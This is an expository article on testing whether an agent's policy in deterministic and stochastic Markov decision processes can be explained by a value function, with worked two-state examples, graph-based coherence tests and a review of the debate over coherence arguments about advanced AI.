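# When an observed policy can be explained by a value function: tests in deterministic and stochastic Markov decision processes

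## Policies, values and the question of fit

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated choice. An agent in some state takes an action, moves to a new state and chooses again. Engineers normally use the model by writing down rewards and computing the best way to act. An observer can also use it in reverse, when they know what an agent does in every state but not what it is after, to ask whether any assignment of values to the states would make those choices the best available. If a non-constant assignment does, the agent's policy counts as coherent. Constant assignments are excluded because they make every choice equally good and so fit any behaviour.

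### Environments and policies

Markov decision processes date from the late 1950s. *MDP Geometry, Normalization and Value Free Solvers* (2024) lists value iteration and policy iteration as the main algorithms for solving them. Richard Bellman published value iteration in 1957, and Ronald Howard published policy iteration in 1960. Both algorithms compute good behaviour from known rewards.

The environment is a Markov decision process without its rewards. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each state, and the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. A successor of $s$ is any state the agent can reach from $s$ in one step.

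An environment with two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move, is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Staying keeps the agent where it is, and moving takes it to the other state. This environment is deterministic because each action has only one possible result in a given state, so $P(B \mid A, \text{move}) = 1$. In a stochastic environment, at least one action can have more than one result from the same state. If moving from A fails one time in five and leaves the agent there, then $P(B \mid A, \text{move}) = 0.8$ and $P(A \mid A, \text{move}) = 0.2$.

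The "Markov" in the name refers to an assumption about memory. Once the present state and action are known, the earlier history adds nothing to the forecast of the next state:

$$P(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t) = P(S_{t+1} \mid S_1, A_1, \dots, S_t, A_t).$$

Whether the Markov assumption is reasonable depends on what the modeller puts into the state. *MDPs and the Bellman Equation Intuitively Explained* illustrates this with a moving particle. If the state records only the particle's position and not its velocity, the previous position also helps predict the next one. Once the state includes velocity, the previous position is no longer needed. The choice of states also matters for coherence, since two decisions can only conflict if they bear on the same states.

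A policy $\pi$ assigns an action $\pi(s)$ to each state $s$. Some policies also depend on time, in which case the action is $\pi(s,t)$, and some choose randomly between actions. The number of policies that do neither is the product of the numbers of actions available in each state. Two states with two actions each give four policies, while ten states with four actions each give $4^{10}$, just over a million. A policy contains more than a record of behaviour, because it also specifies actions in states the agent never visits. For example, the policy of an agent that starts in A and stays there forever still specifies what it would do in B.

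### Rewards and the Bellman equation

An environment becomes a full Markov decision process when we add a reward $R(s,a)$, the number the agent receives for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, sets how much less later rewards count. A reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now.

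The value of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of payoffs that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, \pi(s_t)) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

The infinite sum looks awkward to work with, but it splits into the first payoff and everything after it, and everything after it is just the value of the next state, discounted once. If the agent also takes the best action each time, this gives the Bellman equation:

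$$V(s) = \max_{a} \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right].$$

With finitely many states and actions and $\gamma < 1$, exactly one function $V$ satisfies the equation in every state. A policy is optimal if the action it takes in each state attains the maximum.

The two-state environment is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose staying in B gives a reward of 1, every other action gives 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. If staying is optimal in B, then $V(B) = 1 + 0.9\,V(B)$, so $V(B) = 10$. In A, moving is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and staying forever is worth 0, so $V(A) = 9$. Staying is indeed optimal in B, since moving to A would be worth only $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$. The optimal policy is therefore to move from A and stay in B. A has a value of 9 even though no action there gives a reward, because the agent can reach B in one step and collect rewards by staying there.

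The door that sticks changes the sum only slightly. An attempt to leave A now succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in A to try again, so

$$V(A) = 0.9\,\bigl(0.8 \times 10 + 0.2\,V(A)\bigr),$$

which gives $V(A) = 7.2/0.82$, or about 8.78. The best policy is the same as before and the delay costs about 0.22.

Some problems end at a fixed time and give a reward only at the end. They need no discount factor, but the value of a state depends on how many turns remain. The forum post *Coherence of Caches and Agents* describes such a game. The player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and picks one of four operations each turn: add 2; subtract 1; double the number if it is divisible by 5 and otherwise leave it unchanged; or halve the number if it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. If the result would fall outside that range, the number stays the same. The score depends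 only on the final number.

Suppose that the score is the final number and that the player holds 23 with two turns left. The four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70. With one turn left, 25 can become 76 (triple it and add 1), while 70 can become at most 72, 23 at most 70 and 22 at most 24. So the value of 23 with two turns left is 76, and the right move is to add 2, even though 70 is the largest number the player can reach in one turn. The player finds this move by working backwards from the end, comparing at each turn only the values of the numbers one step ahead.

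### The question in reverse

All of these calculations began with the rewards. An observer who knows the environment and the policy, but not the rewards, can look for values that would make the policy's choices optimal. The observer cannot recover the agent's exact rewards, because the best actions would have been the same if the reward for staying in B had been 5 instead of 1. But the observer can test whether any values fit the policy.

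*Coherence of Caches and Agents* explains why an observer might be able to check a policy without knowing the rewards. Its example is a stored table (a cache) of Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. Anyone who finds 3, 5 and 11 in a row knows the table is corrupted, without recomputing the rest. A table of values for the number game can be checked in the same way. The entry for 23 with two turns left must equal the largest of the entries for 23, 25, 22 and 70 with one turn left, whatever scores are assigned to the final numbers. This relation follows from the rules of the game, so an observer can use it without knowing what the player wants. A table is coherent if all such local relations hold. A policy comes with no table to inspect, so the question becomes whether it could have been derived from some coherent table.

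Economists had asked a similar question long before. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to build the theory of demand on what consumers buy instead of on utilities that nobody can observe. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another was within her budget, her choice reveals a preference for the first over the second. Enough such choices can contradict each other. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* gives the example of an agent that trades a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie, when it could have kept what it had each time. No ranking puts each of the three above the one it replaced. In a Markov decision process, the states within reach correspond to the affordable baskets. Unlike a shopper, who consumes what she buys, the agent has to choose again from its new state, so the value of a state includes what the agent can get to from there.

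The version for Markov decision processes comes from the forum LessWrong, where Dylan Xu (under the username dx26), Richard Ngo and Martín Soto published *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* in March 2024. Arguments about the dangers of advanced AI often assume a "coherent" agent that maximises some utility function. Xu, Ngo and Soto objected that this notion had remained informal, and proposed a numerical score for policies in small environments. In the comments, John Wentworth suggested a more direct check. An agent whose goal lies far in the future gets no reward from the next step itself, so its values should satisfy the Bellman equation with the reward term set to zero. If the values and the transition probabilities are both known, one can check this state by state. Wentworth then considered cases where less is known. If the probabilities are unknown, one can ask whether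 any probabilities would make the values fit. If only the policy is known, one can ask whether any values would fit it.

One of the post's authors objected that the last of these questions is trivial, since some value function is always consistent with a given policy. Wentworth replied that this is true only if the agent can receive a reward at every step. Otherwise, no value function fits some policies, such as one where the agent moves from A to B when it could have stayed in A, and from B to A when it could have stayed in B. An author then agreed and suggested defining a part of the environment that has no rewards, so that only the exits have value.

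### Two states, four policies

Wentworth's counterexample lives in the two-state environment, this time with no rewards attached. The four policies and the paths they produce are these:

| In A | In B | Path from A | Path from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | A, A, A, … | B, B, B, … |
| move | stay | A, B, B, … | B, B, B, … |
| stay | move | A, A, A, … | B, A, A, … |
| move | move | A, B, A, B, … | B, A, B, A, … |

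An agent that moves from A to B and stays there looks like it wants to be in B, and one that moves from B to A and stays there looks like it wants to be in A. An agent that always stays where it is could be content, lazy, or an object without wants, such as a stone.

The policy that always moves is the odd one out. When the agent leaves A although it could have stayed, B seems to be worth more to it than A. When it then leaves B although it could have stayed, A seems to be worth more than B. Both cannot be true of $V(A)$ and $V(B)$. Moving is free in this model, but if each move had a small fee, the agent would keep paying it only to return to where it started.

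Moving back and forth between A and B suggests that an agent is confused, but does not prove it. A ferry captain does the same thing rationally, because the passengers pay for the crossing. If the agent values the crossing itself, comparing the values of the two banks will not explain its behavior. The values could also depend on time. If B is the better place to be at noon and A is better at one o'clock, then $V(A)$ and $V(B)$ must be defined separately for each hour, and the contradiction needs to be re-examined.

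Two tests make the suspicion precise. A policy passes the successor test if there is a non-constant $V$ for which it always picks the action with the highest expected next-state value. It passes the final-value test if it is optimal for some non-constant values on final or terminal states alone, with no payoff before them. A terminal state is one that the agent never leaves once it enters. Wentworth (as johnswentworth, 2024) set up the final-value test for deterministic environments in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. In that setup, the process ends at a fixed time $T$, only the state at time $T$ has value, and the policy may depend on the time as well as on the state.

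## Which payoffs are allowed decides whether a policy can fail

Both tests forbid payoffs for the actions themselves. Without that rule, every policy would pass, including the one that moves back and forth between A and B forever. Payoffs can depend on the state and the action, on the state alone, or on the final state alone, and each narrower choice gives an observer fewer ways to explain what the agent does.

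### Payoffs on actions

Suppose the payoff may depend on both the state and the action. Then an observer can make any policy $\pi$ optimal by charging the agent whenever it departs from $\pi$:

$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a = \pi(s), \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ always receives a payoff of 0. No payoff is above 0, so no other policy can do better. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove this as Proposition 3 of *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Their version also covers policies that choose at random, by giving a payoff of 0 to every action the policy sometimes takes. If $\pi$ is deterministic, it is the only optimal policy, at least when "optimal" means best from every state. But if the agent always starts in the same state, a policy that differs from $\pi$ only in states the agent never reaches does equally well.

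For the policy that always moves between A and B, the observer charges 1 for staying. Both states then have a value of 0, so $V$ is constant, and one might hope to rule the explanation out by insisting on a non-constant $V$. That does not work. Choose any $V$ at all and set

$$R(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a] - c(s,a),$$

where the charge $c(s,a)$ is 0 for the policy's own action and 1 for every other. When we put this into the Bellman equation, the policy's action is worth $V(s)$ and every other action is worth $V(s) - 1$. So $V$ is the value function for these rewards, and $\pi$ is again the only optimal policy.

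With $V(A) = 10$, $V(B) = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the formula gives payoffs of $10$ for leaving A and $0$ for staying there. In B, it gives $-9$ for moving and $-1$ for staying. The agent's behavior is odd, since it leaves the state it values much more, but the arithmetic is consistent. The agent leaves A because doing so has a payoff of $10$, and the payoff of $-9$ for returning exactly offsets the discounted value of being in A one step later, $0.9 \times 10 = 9$.

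Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, remark that an observer could explain a policy by giving any positive reward to its action in each state and zero to the other actions. This can fail if the rewards differ between states. For example, suppose the policy always stays in its current state, and the reward is 1 for staying in A and 100 for staying in B. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying in A forever is worth 10, while moving to B and staying there is worth 900, so the agent should leave A. Giving the policy's action the same positive reward in every state avoids the problem.

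The main result of Cao and colleagues concerns agents that choose partly at random. They add a bonus to the agent's payoff, equal to a positive constant $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choice, which is a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions. This is called entropy regularisation. Such an agent takes every action with some positive probability and takes better actions more often. By their Theorem 1, for any policy of this kind and any function $V$ there is exactly one reward under which the policy is optimal and $V$ is its value function:

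$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

This is plausible because a reward function has more free numbers than a policy. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, a reward function consists of $nk$ numbers, while a policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. The difference is $n$, one free number for each state, and the formula lets the observer choose those numbers as the values $V(s)$. In the environment with A and B, there are four rewards and two probabilities of moving, so the agent's behaviour leaves two values undetermined.

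Setting $V$ to zero everywhere leaves $R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The agent then likes an action more the more often it takes it, and does not care where the action leads. Cao and colleagues note that many methods for inferring rewards from behaviour tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent. Under another choice of $V$, the same behaviour is the pursuit of a distant goal. Every choice of $V$ gives a reward that fits the policy, so an observer who sees the agent in only one environment cannot tell these rewards apart or find behaviour that contradicts them. Cao and colleagues show that observing the agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, fixes the reward up to an added constant. The agent's behaviour in a further environment could then contradict that reward.

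*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers sets of policies rather than single policies. A designer wants a reward that makes every policy in a set of acceptable ones optimal and every other policy worse. The reward may depend on the current state and action but not on the earlier history. The paper shows that for some sets no such reward exists. One example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state.

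In the environment with A and B, this means telling the agent to settle in one state, no matter which. The agent can do that by moving from A and staying in B, or by staying in A and moving from B. If both policies are optimal from every state, then staying and moving are both optimal in each state. Any combination of these choices is then optimal too, including always staying and always moving, so no reward can make only the first two policies optimal.

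Skalse and colleagues work through an environment with this same structure, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and an equal chance of starting in either state. Their numbers show how closely the four policies depend on each other. Write $r_{AB}$ for the payoff for going from A to B, $r_{AA}$ for staying in A, and so on. The expected totals are

$$\begin{aligned} J_{\text{settle in A}} &= \tfrac12(3r_{AA} + r_{BA}), & J_{\text{settle in B}} &= \tfrac12(3r_{BB} + r_{AB}), \\ J_{\text{always stay}} &= r_{AA} + r_{BB}, & J_{\text{always move}} &= r_{AB} + r_{BA}. \end{aligned}$$

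It follows that

$$J_{\text{settle in A}} + J_{\text{settle in B}} = 1.5\,J_{\text{always stay}} + 0.5\,J_{\text{always move}}.$$

No choice of rewards can make the two settling policies both score higher than the other two, or both score lower. There are 24 ways to rank four policies without ties, or 12 if we treat the two settling policies as interchangeable. Skalse and colleagues found by computer that only six of the 12 can come from a reward. Any of the four policies can still come first, so the restrictions concern only the order of the rest.

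Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. This happened more often when the policies in a set differed more from each other.

### Payoffs on states

Now let the payoff depend only on the state. An agent in A receives $R(A)$ whether it stays or leaves, so the Bellman equation becomes

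$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_a \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a].$$

The payoff $R(s)$ is outside the maximum, so it is the same whichever action the agent takes in $s$. It can give the agent a reason to reach $s$, but the choice of action there depends only on the values of the next states, which the successor test compares. A policy passes this test exactly when it is optimal for some non-constant state payoff.

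To see this, suppose first that a policy passes the successor test with some non-constant $V$. Define

$$R(s) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,\pi(s)].$$

The policy's action has the highest expected next-state value, so

$$R(s) + \gamma \max_a \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a] = R(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,\pi(s)] = V(s).$$

Thus $V$ satisfies the Bellman equation in every state. The equation has only one solution, so $V$ is the optimal value function for $R$. The policy attains the maximum in every state, so it is optimal. $R$ cannot be constant, because if it were some number $r$ everywhere, $V$ would equal $r/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, but $V$ is not constant.

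For the converse, suppose the policy is optimal for some non-constant $R$, with $0 < \gamma < 1$, and let $V$ be the optimal value function. In each state, the policy's action maximises $R(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a]$. Since $R(s)$ does not depend on the action and $\gamma$ is positive, the same action maximises the expected next-state value. If $V$ were a constant $c$, then $R(s)$ would equal $(1-\gamma)c$ in every state, but $R$ is not constant. So $V$ is not constant either, and the policy passes the successor test.

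The discount factor does not appear in the successor test, so the result is the same for every $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1. The payoffs, however, do change with $\gamma$. For example, suppose the policy moves from A to B and stays in B, with $V(A) = 9$ and $V(B) = 10$. The formula gives $R(A) = 0$ and $R(B) = 1$ for $\gamma = 0.9$, but $R(A) = 4$ and $R(B) = 5$ for $\gamma = 0.5$. The equivalence does not hold at $\gamma = 0$, where every policy is optimal for every $R$ because only the present payoff counts and no action can change it.

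It also makes no difference whether the agent receives the payoff while it is in a state or on arriving there. Giving it on arrival only drops the payoff for the starting state and shifts the others by one step. Payoffs that depend on both the old state and the new one, like the ferry captain's fares, do make a difference. In a deterministic environment, a payoff for going from A to B is a payoff for the action that takes the agent there, so the observer can again explain any policy.

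The table below gives the results for the four policies in the environment with A and B. The third column gives one action payoff that fits each policy, and the fourth gives the inequalities that state payoffs would have to satisfy.

| In A | In B | An action payoff that fits | Condition under state payoffs | Non-constant state payoff exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | charge 1 for moving | $V(A) \ge V(B)$ and $V(B) \ge V(A)$ | no |
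| move | stay | charge 1 for staying in A or leaving B | $V(B) \ge V(A)$ | yes |
| stay | move | charge 1 for leaving A or staying in B | $V(A) \ge V(B)$ | yes |
| move | move | charge 1 for staying | $V(B) \ge V(A)$ and $V(A) \ge V(B)$ | no |

All four policies pass with action payoffs, but only the two that settle in one state pass with state payoffs. The policy that always moves fails, as expected, but so does the policy that always stays. An agent that prefers B should leave A, and vice versa, so staying in both is optimal only if the agent is indifferent. A tiny penalty for moving would fully explain the behaviour, but that is an action payoff. So when a stone fails the successor test, the problem may be that the model has no penalty for moving.

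In larger environments, requiring the values to be non-constant can be a weak requirement. Suppose we add a state C that the agent cannot enter from A or B and cannot leave. The values $V(A) = V(B) = 0$ and $V(C) = 1$ are non-constant, and the policy that always moves between A and B passes with them. We learn nothing about A and B from this, because C is never an option when the agent chooses between them.

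Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover rewards from observed behaviour, arrived at the same comparison. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They relabel the actions so that the policy takes $a_1$ in every state, and let the matrix $P_a$ hold the transition probabilities for action $a$. With state payoffs written as a vector $R$, the policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

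$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0,$$

where $\succeq 0$ means that no entry is negative. The formula looks harder than it is. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the vector of values $V$ under the policy, so the condition is just $P_{a_1}V \succeq P_aV$. In words, the policy's action has at least as high an expected next-state value as any other. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gets to this comparison in a few lines from the Bellman equation. For the policy that always moves between A and B, the condition reduces to $R(B) \ge R(A)$ and $R(A) \ge R(B)$, and only equal payoffs satisfy both.

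The inequalities are linear in $R$, so standard linear programming methods can search for a solution. A solution always exists because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell wanted a reward that was informative about the task, so they looked for one that separated the observed policy from its alternatives as clearly as possible. In a coherence test, a policy fails if only constant payoffs fit it.

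### Payoffs only at the end

State payoffs still allow explanations that have little to do with where the agent ends up. A traveller at a junction can take the coast road, which leads only to her office, or the motorway, which leads only to her home. She takes the coast road. At a railway station, where she can go directly to either place, she goes home.

If the coast road itself can have a payoff, both of her choices can be optimal. For example, home may be worth 1 to her, the office 0 and the drive along the sea 2. If only the destinations have payoffs, the coast road is worth at most as much as the office and the motorway at least as much as home, apart from the same discount on both. Her choice at the junction then implies that the office is worth at least as much to her as home, while her choice at the station implies the reverse. Both choices can be optimal only if she values the two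 equally. She therefore passes the test with state payoffs but fails the final-value test, even though she may simply enjoy the drive.

Wentworth does not regard this as a defect, because the test is meant for agents that act now for the sake of something later. If the observer may choose the earlier rewards freely, any policy can be made optimal by rewarding whatever it does at each step enough to outweigh everything that follows. So a policy that fails the final-value test but still maximises something must be pursuing mostly short-range objectives, such as the traveller's drive. Wentworth regards coherence as a substantial requirement only where long-range objectives dominate.

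He compares this with electric fields. If positive and negative charges can be placed anywhere, they can produce any field, so no observed field can be ruled out. In a vacuum, away from the charges, the field must satisfy much stricter equations, which an observer can check without knowing where the charges are. Payoffs correspond to the charges, and a stretch of the environment without payoffs corresponds to the vacuum. In that stretch, the values must satisfy the same local relation as the table for the number game, whatever the agent's goal.

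The analogy also shows why payoffs need not be confined to the last state. A commenter asked what would happen if the agent also cared about the state at some fixed time in the middle. Wentworth answered that one could extend the theorem to a few scattered payoffs like this, as long as there is plenty of "empty space" between them. Allowing payoffs in more places leaves fewer choices to test, and on the coast road itself there would be none.

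### Does every behaviour maximise something?

Which payoffs to allow is also central to a dispute about advanced AI. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes the kind of argument that started it. An agent with circular preferences, like the one that traded its way from a cookie back to a cookie, would lose money if it paid a little for each swap. According to coherence arguments, an agent that avoids all such predictable losses must act as if it maximised expected utility. Some people concluded from this that a sufficiently capable AI would pursue goals, and might do so dangerously.

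Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that maximising expected utility does not restrict behaviour, because a utility function can rank entire histories and put whatever the agent does at the top. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the objection with a creature that just twitches, which still maximises some utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a forum reply to Shah, restates his argument that maximising a utility function does not make a system goal-directed, since every behaviour maximises some utility function and not every behaviour is goal-directed. The reply accepts this as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

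Shah's first premise is true for the same reason that every policy passes when payoffs can depend on actions. If an agent's utility can depend on its actions, the observer can always choose a utility function that rewards what the agent did.

Wentworth replies that coherence is about whether a system maximises utility over some specific things, such as final states, rather than "over anything at all", and that many policies do not. He writes that the criticism usually reflects ignorance of this, but he exempts Shah in a footnote. Shah says he knew that the claim was misleading in isolation and used it to make a different point. The two positions are mathematically compatible, since Shah's claim is about unrestricted utility functions and Wentworth's theorem is about restricted ones.

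A commenter on Wentworth's post accepted the theorem but questioned restricting utility functions to the sort of thing humans care about. The commenter granted that maximisers of such functions may well look frightening, but asked why we should expect a superintelligence to be one of them. They suspected people of conflating the harmless claim that a system can be represented as maximising something with a much stronger claim about what it maximises. They also complained that the theorem assumes much of what such theorems normally prove. The usual ones derive a utility function from preferences, using arguments about exploitable trades. Wentworth doesn't need these arguments because he starts with an agent that has values over final states and asks which policies fit. The commenter later withdrew this last complaint, saying they had misunderstood the theorem's scope.

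Wentworth said that he used to base the choice of restriction on resources such as money and energy. People will train AI systems to use these efficiently, because people care about them and can easily measure them. He now prefers an answer based on distance. A system that has a large effect on things far away in space or time, for instance by making and carrying out long-term plans, must behave roughly as if it were maximising a utility function over those things.

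The commenter agreed that long-range planners are more worrying, but doubted that the "far away" condition rules out much on its own. If the final state carries some trace of the agent's route, a preference for one route can be restated as a preference about the final state. For example, the traveller's preference for the coast road can be described as a preference for arriving with sand on her tyres. Excluding such cases requires deciding which features of the final state count. The commenter also thought that an agent could have preferences about the distant future without relentlessly maximising some resource in it.

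The commenter seems right that much of the argument depends on the choice of payoffs. If a policy fails the final-value test, no non-trivial payoffs of the allowed kind fit it. The agent may be confused, or it may care about something the observer left out. Arguing that a future AI will be coherent about distant outcomes requires separate evidence that it will care about them, for example from how its developers train it. Wentworth's remark about measurable resources is at least evidence of the right type, though he no longer leads with it.

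AI Impacts suggests another source of evidence, a general pressure towards coherence. An agent that sometimes buys a red ball for fifteen blue ones and sometimes sells one for ten loses five blue balls each time it does both. If it notices, cares about the loss and can change its own preferences, it will probably settle on a price of around twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting the exact sequence of trades it made. That would favour ordinary preferences over the contrived ones in Shah's construction. AI Impacts adds that the pressure may often be too weak to matter. The pressure also acts only on an agent whose choices can frustrate preferences it already has, so it would not affect a creature that wants only to twitch.

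## Testing a policy when every action has a certain result

When every action has a certain result, choosing an action is the same as choosing the next state. The observer can therefore treat each decision as a set of comparisons between the state the agent went to and the states it could have gone to instead. A policy passes the successor test if some non-constant values agree with all of these comparisons. The observer can check this without guessing any values, by drawing the comparisons as a graph and looking for cycles.

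### The comparison graph

The graph has one dot for each state. For each state $s$, the observer draws an arrow from the successor that the policy picks to every other successor of $s$. An arrow from X to Y therefore means that the agent moved to X when it could have moved to Y. Two actions that lead to the same state count as one option, and a state with only one successor adds no arrows.

The agent in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* that trades a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie is a good first case. If it strictly prefers what it takes to what it could have kept, then

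$$V(\text{carrot}) > V(\text{cookie}), \quad V(\text{pizza}) > V(\text{carrot}), \quad V(\text{cookie}) > V(\text{pizza}).$$

Together these give $V(\text{cookie}) > V(\text{pizza}) > V(\text{carrot}) > V(\text{cookie})$, which is impossible. In the graph, the arrows run from cookie to pizza, pizza to carrot, and carrot back to cookie. If the food the agent takes only has to be at least as good as the one it gives up, each $>$ becomes $\ge$, and the three foods must have the same value.

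Suppose the agent can also swap a cookie for soup, or soup for a cookie. When it has a cookie it still takes the carrot, which adds an arrow from carrot to soup. If it swaps soup for a cookie, that adds an arrow from cookie to soup. Both arrows that touch soup then point towards it, and the values 0 for soup and 1 for everything else fit all the choices. But if the agent keeps its soup, the second arrow runs from soup to cookie. Soup is then part of a cycle with the other three foods, so all four must have the same value.

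A graph is strongly connected if one can get from any dot to any other by following the arrows. Any other graph splits into strongly connected components, the largest groups of dots within which this is possible. A dot on no cycle is a component by itself. The graph with soup has two components if the agent swaps its soup for a cookie, and one if it keeps the soup.

The whole test has three steps:

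1. Draw the comparison graph.
2. Find its strongly connected components.
3. Look up the result in the table below, which assumes at least two states.

| Components | Values that fit the policy |
|---|---|
| Every state is a component by itself | Strict values exist |
| Some component has several states, and some arrow joins two components | No strict values, but some weak values make at least one choice strictly better than an alternative |
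| There are several components, one of them has several states, and no arrow joins two | Non-constant weak values exist, but all of them are indifferent at every choice |
| All states are in one component | Only constant values |

The first row holds because strict values exist exactly when the graph has no cycle. Around a cycle, each state would need a higher value than the next, so the first state would need a higher value than itself. If there is no cycle, let $V(X)$ be the number of arrows in the longest route that starts at X. This number is finite because no route can visit a state twice. If an arrow runs from X to Y, one can put it in front of any route from Y to get a longer route from X, so $V(X) \ge V(Y) + 1$. The chosen state is therefore always strictly better than the alternatives. (If there are no arrows at all, any values will do.)

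Non-constant weak values exist exactly when the graph is not strongly connected. An arrow from X to Y requires $V(X) \ge V(Y)$, so a route from X to Y requires the same. In a strongly connected graph, there are routes both ways between any two states, so all values must be equal. If the graph is not strongly connected, there are states X and Y with no route from Y to X. We can then assign 0 to Y and every state reachable from Y, and 1 to all other states, including X. Only an arrow from a state with value 0 to a state with value 1 would violate the requirement, and no such arrow exists because every state reachable from a state with value 0 also has value 0.

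The same construction separates the second row from the third. If an arrow from X to Y joins two components, no route leads back from Y to X, so the construction gives $V(X) = 1$ and $V(Y) = 0$. At least one choice is then strictly better than an alternative. An arrow inside a component lies on a cycle, so its two ends must have equal values. If every arrow lies inside a component, the agent must be indifferent at every choice.

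The test is fast because a depth-first search finds the graph's components in time proportional to the number of states plus the number of arrows. With $n$ states and at most $k$ actions in each, there are at most $n(k-1)$ arrows. The general inequalities for state payoffs need linear programming, but here each inequality compares only two values, so a graph search is enough.

Economists test shoppers' choices in almost the same way. *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs* (2015) describes a graph with a dot for each purchase and an arrow from one purchase to another if the shopper's choices reveal a preference for the first over the second. By a theorem of Sydney Afriat, some utility function explains the purchases exactly when this graph has no directed cycle. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016) gives a running time for such a check that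 is quadratic in the number of budgets, as expected if every budget may need to be compared with every other. An agent in a Markov decision process usually has only a few successors in each state, so its graph has far fewer arrows.

### Two rules for ties

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* gives two definitions of what it means for a value function to fit a policy. They differ only when several options tie for the highest value. Under the first, the policy must choose randomly among the tied options. Under the second, it may choose any of them, as long as it never takes a lower-valued option over a higher-valued one.

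Under the first rule, a policy that never chooses randomly cannot have faced a tie. Every arrow therefore means "strictly better", and the policy passes exactly when the graph has no cycle. Under the second rule, an arrow means only "at least as good". Constant values then fit every policy, so the observer has to exclude them separately.

The first rule also works for policies that involve random choice. If the agent chooses randomly between X and Y, the two must have equal values, and both must be better than any option it never takes. The observer merges X and Y into one dot and looks for cycles as before, counting an arrow from the merged dot to itself as a cycle. If the agent chooses randomly among all its options in every state, there are no strict arrows, and even constant values fit. The first rule therefore excludes constant values only if the agent never takes one of its options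 in at least one state.

Economists have a similar pair of conditions. As *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) explains, the strong axiom of revealed preference describes shoppers who have a single best basket for each budget, while the generalised axiom also allows ties. Under the generalised axiom, a cycle is a contradiction only if at least one preference in it is strict. If a shopper always likes having more, and she buys one basket when another would have left her with change, she must strictly prefer the one she bought. This excludes a constant utility function. An agent in a Markov decision process has no change left over, so nothing in the environment itself excludes constant values.

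Excluding them can still leave values that explain none of the policy's choices. For example, the policy of always moving between A and B belongs in the third row of the table if the environment also contains the isolated state C. The food trader that swaps its soup for a cookie belongs in the second row, because its values explain why it avoids soup but not why it trades the other three foods in a circle. An observer who wants the values to explain at least one choice should accept only policies in the first two rows.

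### How many policies pass

How hard the test is to pass depends on how many comparisons the environment offers. Suppose there are $n$ items and, for each pair, one decision in which the agent takes one of the two items and keeps it. There are $n(n-1)/2$ decisions and so $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ policies. The observer leaves the decision points out of the graph because they are never options themselves. If they were included, each would form its own component, and every policy would pass the weak test.

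Exactly $n!$ policies pass the strict test, one for each ranking of the items. Each ranking gives a policy that always takes the higher-ranked item, and different rankings give different policies because they disagree about at least one pair. Conversely, if a policy passes, its strict values can't be equal for any two items, because the agent chooses between every pair. The values therefore rank the items, and the policy follows that ranking.

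The weak test is easier to pass. To count the policies that fail it, one counts the ways of choosing between the pairs that produce a strongly connected graph. This gives:

| Items | Policies | Pass strictly | Pass weakly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 40 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 120 | 480 |
| 6 | 32,768 | 720 | 10,448 |

With three items, only the two policies that cycle through all three fail, one in each direction. An agent that made every choice beforehand by tossing a coin would pass three times out of four, so a pass is very little evidence. With four items, 16 policies pass weakly but not strictly. In each of them, the agent's choices cycle among three of the items, and it either always or never chooses the fourth.

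With ten items, an agent that chose by coin toss would pass the strict test about once in 9.7 million tries. It would pass the weak test about 4% of the time, nearly always because one item won or lost all nine of its comparisons. Passing the strict test with ten items is therefore strong evidence against random choice, but many simple rules, such as always taking the heavier item, would also pass.

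### Values on final states

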